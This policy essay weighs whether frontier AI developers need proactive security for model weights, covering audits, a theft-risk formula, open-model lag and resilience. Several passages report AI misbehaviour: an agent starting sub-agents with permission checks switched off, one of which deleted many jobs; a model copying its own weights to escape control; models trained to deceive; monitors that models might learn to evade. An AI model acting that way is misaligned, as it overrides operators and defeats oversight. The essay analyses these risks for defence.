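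Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen thinks better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can reach. These measures could slow model development. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity researchers would lose in them, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put most of its effort into the computing side and left out the matching physical security.

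### Scores for company frameworks

Outsiders can grade a developer's published safety commitments even if they can't inspect its systems. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management principles used in safety-critical industries, grouped under identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

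The method is open, and anyone can dispute a particular score, but it measures only documents. For example, METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the Code. METR states that it doesn't believe the document represents the state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. A rater could still score the framework, even though the developer has no staff, data centre or model weights.

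A low score is still useful because nobody can check a company against commitments it hasn't stated. Even a high score means only that the commitments are specific enough to start checking. The scores also go out of date quickly, because companies revise their frameworks, as Anthropic and Google have both done since the scoring.

### Who should do the checking

| | Internal audit | Outside auditors | Government examiners |
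|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Systems, staff and unredacted documents all year | What the contract allows, usually for a few weeks or months | What the law compels, plus classified intelligence about attackers |
| Independence | Weak, unless the auditors report to the board | Moderate, because the company chooses and pays them | Strong commercially, but open to political pressure |
| Secrecy | Findings stay inside the company | Auditors hold secrets and become targets themselves | The state can protect findings, but may also withhold them from the public |

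Internal auditors are best placed to find activity that nobody is monitoring. Anthropic's August report describes a case in which an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. The company found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent made a mistake, but can't confirm this without a record. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing a list of employees with a list of monitored accounts, but only if the auditor's manager was willing to hear about it.

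Outside reviewers can assess a company's claims in depth if the company gives them access to unpublished evidence. For its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark every conclusion that rests on evidence the public can't see. METR (2026) also published reviews of both the original report and the revisions Anthropic was expected to make, so readers could see what the criticism had achieved. A review of the weight security appendix with similar access would be more valuable than another estimate made without it, because it could establish whether the hidden caveats matter.

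Such a review depends on somebody asking for it. Anthropic's scaling policy has rules for selecting outside reviewers, giving them access and deciding what their reviews contain. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. He wants the trust to request one next time. Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support their funding, access and independence. Funding is the hardest of these, because an evaluator who needs the developer to renew a contract has a reason to be lenient.

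Governments can also question companies about their security, but questions alone don't test it. In a letter that Rep. Casar's office (2026) released about the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, members of Congress complained that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have detected the break-ins. They may be right, but they were relying on what Anthropic had told them. An examiner with legal authority could have run a similar test and checked whether Anthropic's systems detected it.

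Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, believes that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and its own specialists. Their case is strongest at SL4 and above. Hollin can hire people who behave like a criminal gang, but it can't hire an intelligence service, and a private red team's failure to break in is no evidence that an intelligence service would fail. A developer's own government is probably the only body that can both test a claim that the developer can stop states and keep the results from the attackers, but the government's examiners would learn exactly how to get in.

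Some findings have to stay secret, whoever does the checking. Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses in its monitoring, partly to keep them out of the training data of future models, which might otherwise learn how to avoid the monitoring. But a company can publish a good deal without helping an attacker. Hollin decides to publish the grade of attacker its testers imitated, the date of the test, the number of attempts, the sites covered and the number of exceptions still open. In its first attempt at this statement, Hollin has to report that the testers covered one of its three sites.

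## Whether managing systemic risk requires proactive security

The leading developers can at best stop criminals and some insiders. Protection against the most capable states would take years to build and would slow their work. Whether they should build it depends on a further claim, that nobody can manage systemic risk without security that is in place before an attack. The argument for this claim runs as follows:

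1. Some frontier models could enable harm on a large scale.
2. Developers limit this harm with safety mitigations, such as refusals, filters and account bans, which work only while the developer controls the model.
3. Theft or tampering takes that control away.
4. Nobody can recall a stolen copy or undo the harm that a tampered model has already done.
5. Therefore, protection has to be in place before the attack.

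The conclusion also requires that the harm left after a theft be unacceptable and that nothing except security can reduce it enough. This premise is easy to leave out, but most of the objections below are directed at it.

Evidence for the second premise comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the safety non-profit SaferAI found much the same with the previous version, GLM-5.2. That model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber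 and dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

The second premise has exceptions. A developer can try to leave a dangerous ability out of the weights, as Moonshot did with some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill, and this mitigation still partly works if the weights are stolen. The fourth premise is weaker for tampering than for theft, because a developer that notices tampering in time can restore a clean checkpoint.

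### How the argument fares for each risk

The argument is strongest for biological weapons, because one small group could do enormous harm with a stolen model and society can't repair its defences quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that detecting biological threats and producing countermeasures takes longer to scale up than defending against cyberattacks. It is uncertain whether a small group could do that much harm, since it would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and nobody knows how much of the difficulty a model removes. A model probably makes nuclear weapons only a little easier to build, since the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material.

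There is plenty of evidence that models can find and exploit software flaws, and a cyberattack needs no laboratory. But defenders can use the same models to find and fix the same flaws, so the damage from a stolen model depends heavily on how much of this work they have already done.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the threat may come from the model itself rather than from someone trying to steal it. A model that copies its own weights to an outside server has escaped all of its developer's controls, so limits on outbound data and restricted permissions serve safety as much as security. These measures are not sufficient, however, because an agent could do great damage through access its developer gave it, without any weights leaving the developer's systems.

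The case for proactive security is weakest for harmful manipulation, at least where theft is concerned. Public models already write persuasive text, and a thief would still have to find an audience. Tampering is more worrying, because someone who subtly altered a popular model's answers would reach its existing users. A developer worried about manipulation should therefore prioritize signed checkpoints and code review over limits on outbound data. Signing and review would not help, however, if the company's own leadership ordered the change.

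### A simple model of the remaining risk

Let *s* be the share of harm that safety mitigations prevent while the developer controls the model. Let *t* be the chance that someone steals the model and misuses it without restriction. If there is no theft, a share of 1 − s still gets through. If there is one, all of the harm does. As a share of the harm with no mitigations at all, the remaining risk is:

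R = (1 − t)(1 − s) + t

| Harm prevented by safeguards (s) | Chance of theft and misuse (t) | Remaining risk (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 10% | 10.9% |
| 95% | 2% | 6.9% |
| 99% | 2% | 3.0% |

These inputs are invented, but comparing the second and third rows is fair because each improvement cuts one kind of failure to a fifth. Better security reduces risk more here because theft accounts for 10 of the original 14.5 percentage points. Perfecting only the safeguards would still leave a risk of t, and perfecting only security would leave a risk of 1 − s.

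The formula simplifies to R = 1 − s(1 − t), which multiplies the share of harm that safeguards prevent (s) by the chance that the model isn't stolen (1 − t). If the safeguards prevent no harm, protecting the model from theft doesn't lower the risk. If they prevent half the harm, cutting the chance of theft from 10% to 2% lowers the remaining risk only from 55% to 51%. Safeguards that weak may be realistic. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, Help Net Security's summary of the international safety report, gives a success rate of about 50% for attackers who have ten attempts at a prompt injection, in which they slip their own instructions into a model's input. But that rate doesn't measure the share of harm that gets through, because a developer can ban an account after the third attempt and most successful tricks don't lead to a catastrophe.

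The risk model's most questionable assumption is that a theft releases all of the harm, as if everyone got the unrestricted AI model. A thief who keeps the copy private might do much less harm. If a theft releases only a share *k* of the harm, the last term becomes *kt*. With *k* at 0.3, the remaining risk starts at 7.5%. Better safeguards reduce it to 3.9% and better security only to 5.5%, so safeguards now rank ahead of security. The two improvements are equally good when *k* is 0.5. *k* could be close to 1 for a biological weapon or if the thief publishes the weights, but it is probably far lower for manipulation.

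The formula also leaves out tampering, which lowers s instead of raising t, and the possibility that one improvement may cost far more than the other. It ignores time, and it counts harm that people could do with another AI model as if it depended on this one. Open models make these last two omissions serious.

### Open models follow within months

A developer that spends heavily to keep its model secret seems to get only a short-lived benefit if a comparable model will soon be free to download. Saxe made this point in July 2026 in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Criminals can run an open model privately, as a team of agents that carry out each stage of a break-in, whereas Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview.

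Several sources examine how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a broad index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates since 2025, including Barry's estimate for cyber ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Two government bodies report their own tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

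| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | General | 93 days |
| | Amazon Ergo (best American) | General | 177 days |
| Barry, 16 October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| | | Cyber | About 4 months |
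| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months on average |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they are made on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, and the gap will keep growing each day until a better open model appears. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones, probably because developers can prepare their models for tests they can see.

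The gap in cyber ability seems to have narrowed. AISI put it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a Claude model released less than seven months earlier, at roughly half the price per run. The test networks had no active defenders, and AISI warns against applying the result to other abilities, so the length of the gap in biology is mostly a guess.

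Half a year is a reasonable working figure for how far open models lag closed ones in cyber ability, but it understates how long a theft would matter. The estimates count from a closed model's public release, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Hollin plans to finish training its next model in March and release it in September. If an open equivalent follows six or seven months after release, it will arrive the following March or April. Someone who stole the weights as soon as training ended would be ahead of the public for a year or more.

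Defenders can do a lot with that time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Had someone stolen and published Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have gained access to it at the same time as defenders.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws from these fixes and built attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for an attacker to read the files on their computer. If defenders use a head start to find and fix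 thousands of flaws, they also give attackers thousands of fixes to study, and software makers need part of that head start to deliver the fixes.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) doubts that the head start mattered so much. He had written a few weeks earlier that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in the level of risk. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, called Black October, then made him nervous about the claim, though he largely stands by it. He now thinks "fine" may be too mild a word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

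Lambert is right that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, and predictions of immediate disaster look exaggerated. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos to repair software, so its effect in September is weak evidence about what the same ability would have done in April, when defenders had barely begun.

The objection succeeds against one version of the argument, because once an open model matches a closed one in every dangerous ability, theft of the closed one adds almost nothing to the risk. Until then, security delays attackers' access to those abilities by months, and the value of that delay depends on how defenders use it.

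### Distillation spreads the abilities anyway

A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, so it may not need the weights. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that such copies don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied a day later, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the cyber ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example.

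If he is right, guarding the weights of a released model protects less than developers think. But distilling a model requires collecting many of its answers, which outsiders can't do when only Hollin's staff can use it. A criminal group that could run a stolen model on rented chips may also lack the means to distil one. The objection therefore applies most to rival laboratories copying a released model, and least to criminals trying to copy an unreleased one.

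### No laboratory can stop a determined state

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A model cannot be locked away while it is in use. The isolation that SL5 requires is also so burdensome that a company under commercial pressure might adopt something weaker and call it equivalent.

Weaker protection would still have some value even if all of this is true. If criminals and insiders account for 6 percentage points of the 10% chance of theft and states for the other 4, stopping all the criminals and insiders but none of the states would cut the remaining risk from 14.5% to 8.8%. Criminals may also be more likely than an intelligence service to sell or publish what they steal.

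Delaying a theft also helps, because Hollin only has to keep a state out until publicly downloadable models catch up with the one it is protecting. If the operation took eighteen months instead of three, the stolen model would probably no longer be special. Delay helps less if the intruder stays in the network and waits for the next model.

If a model needs protection against states and that protection is impossible, the objection is a reason to delay the model or not train it, rather than to do without security. OpenAI's rule of halting at its Critical threshold followed the same logic.

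### The money would do more for society's resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that controlling which models exist and who can use them gets harder as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper proposes reducing the harm an AI capability causes at any given level of availability. Society can do this by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them, or remedying the damage. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, DNA synthesis companies could refuse to make dangerous sequences, hospitals could detect an outbreak sooner, and laboratories could develop vaccines faster.

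In the formula, resilience scales the total risk. If society could absorb half of any harm, the remaining risk would fall from 14.5% to about 7%, nearly as low as the improvement in security brings it. Unlike security, resilience would also halve the harm from open models, rivals outside European and Californian rules, and misuse through ordinary accounts. For abilities that are already public, the objection is right, and further spending to protect the weights from theft would be wasted.

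Security and resilience complement each other for abilities that are still new. Improving both would leave a remaining risk of about 3.5%. Resilience takes time to build, and early theft of a model reduces the time available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that publishing weights can help defenders, who can adapt a model to their own systems. Whether this lowers the overall risk depends on whether defenders adapt faster than abilities improve and reach attackers. In biology they probably wouldn't, because a vaccine programme takes much longer than downloading a model.

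There is also little evidence yet of how well resilience works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts uneven and largely untested. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) strongly supports preparing society for open models, but says this preparation must reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them. Bernardi and colleagues likewise call their approach complementary.

The money for a developer's security and for society's defences also comes from different budgets. Hollin pays for its own security, while governments, hospitals and software companies pay for most of society's defences. If Hollin cancelled its secure room, the savings wouldn't go to vaccines. Some developers, however, can fund both. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to philanthropy and runs a programme on AI resilience, although the programme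 doesn't seem to focus mainly on catastrophic risks.

### Secrecy hides mistakes and concentrates power

A company that tightens its security also becomes harder to examine. Internal models already operate with little or no outside scrutiny, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out, although they include the most capable and least restricted ones. The law doesn't reliably require that scrutiny. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) explains that a model trained and used only inside a company falls outside the Code, because the AI Act covers only models placed on the EU market. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, also requires access to the weights.

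The more dangerous an ability is, the more power its owner gains by keeping it from everyone else. If only three companies had a model that could find flaws in almost any software, they would decide which banks, hospitals and governments got to repair theirs first. Z.ai used this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. It said that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control them. Z.ai was promoting a competing product, but the complaint is fair.

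Hollin can address some of these concerns. It can keep its weights secret and still publish its test results, open exceptions and incidents. It can also let evaluators study the model in its isolated room. Good internal security can limit the company's leaders too. If a signed checkpoint needs two people's approval and the log goes to an outside body, a chief executive can't quietly order a version that favours one political party. But the rule has to cover the chief executive, and companies tend to exempt people in that position.

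Theft would also be a poor way to spread power. Stolen weights would most likely go to a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or a rival company rather than to small security teams. A developer that wants wider access can sell it, give it to vetted defenders or publish the weights once the danger has passed.

But none of these measures determines who should control a very powerful model. Two-person approval stops one person from abusing the model alone, but it doesn't prevent a decision that the whole board supports or a government imposes. Security also makes it harder to take the model away from whoever controls it. That is good if the controller is accountable to somebody, so stronger protection should come with stronger outside oversight, including legal powers to enter and inspect.

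### Security slows safety research

Developers improve their safeguards by studying why models misbehave, and compartments and restricted tools make that research harder. In the formula, the objection is that lowering t also lowers s.

By the formula's rough estimate, cutting the chance of theft from 10% to 2% still reduces expected harm unless the added security lowers the share of harm that safeguards prevent from 95% to below about 87%. The share could fall that far if security stopped a developer's researchers from finding a serious fault. More often, the researchers would wait weeks for the shared machines, which is annoying but much less dangerous.

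The models that safety researchers most need are also among the worst to have stolen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists among them the "helpful-only" versions that testers use, which have no refusals for a thief to remove, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to deceive or cheat in order to study that behaviour.

The article proposes "differential" security. A company would list every internal model and derivative, and automatically sort them by what each can do, what it can reach and what a thief could do with it. Models that pose more risk than the company's best public model would get much stronger protection, designed to withstand at least OC4 attackers, while work on the others could stay quick. The article also recommends asking staff what restrictions they could tolerate before designing the controls. Hollin didn't ask, and its researchers made five private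 copies of the weights to avoid a queue.

### Useful, necessary and sufficient

People who say that managing systemic risk "requires" security may mean that security is useful, necessary or sufficient. It is useful if it lowers the remaining risk, necessary if no combination of other measures would bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and sufficient if it would achieve that level on its own.

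Proactive security is easily shown to be useful, but whether it is necessary depends on how much remaining risk is acceptable, which hardly anyone has stated. If the acceptable level is 5% of the unmitigated harm and the chance of theft is 10%, better security is necessary, because even perfect safeguards would leave 10%. If society could absorb nine-tenths of the harm, the remaining risk would be about 1.5%, and the developer could stay under the limit without further security. AI Frontiers contrasts AI with aviation, where the American regulator accepts less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. The Code instead lets each developer decide what is acceptable. A developer that sets a loose enough limit can therefore conclude, consistently with the formula, that it doesn't need much security.

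If a model could help start a pandemic, almost any defensible limit on risk would be strict enough to make security necessary. For other models, whether security is necessary changes over time.

| Model and period | Is security useful? | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint with no dangerous ability | Yes, mainly against tampering | Against theft, no; against tampering, yes, because a fault can persist into the finished model |
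| Unreleased model with a new dangerous ability | Yes, against theft, tampering and the model's own agents | Yes, unless society can already absorb the harm |
| Released closed model that is ahead of open ones | Yes, though distillation reduces the benefit | Yes for weapons; for cyber offence, at least until defenders have used their head start |
| Closed model that open ones match in every dangerous ability | Yes, for the integrity of the service | Against theft, no; against tampering, yes if many people rely on it |
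| Model with published weights | Yes, to keep the official files genuine | Against theft, no |

The third and fourth rows are hard to tell apart in practice, because an open model can catch up in one ability but not another. Before relaxing its protection, Hollin should compare the two models on each dangerous ability, with the safeguards removed from both.

Security alone is never enough to manage systemic risk. A perfectly secured model with the safeguards in the first row of the formula's table would still leave 5% of the harm, because some users would get past its refusals. AISI's agents attacked outsiders even though no one had stolen or altered a model. A company could also protect its weights from every spy and still release a dangerous service.

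The original argument is strongest for an unreleased model with a new dangerous ability. Its safeguards may be unfinished, no open model matches it, defenders haven't begun to prepare, and a thief would have the longest lead. Outsiders also know least about such a model. Its protection has to be in place before the first capable checkpoint exists, so a developer that accepts the argument must commit the money while the danger is still only predicted.
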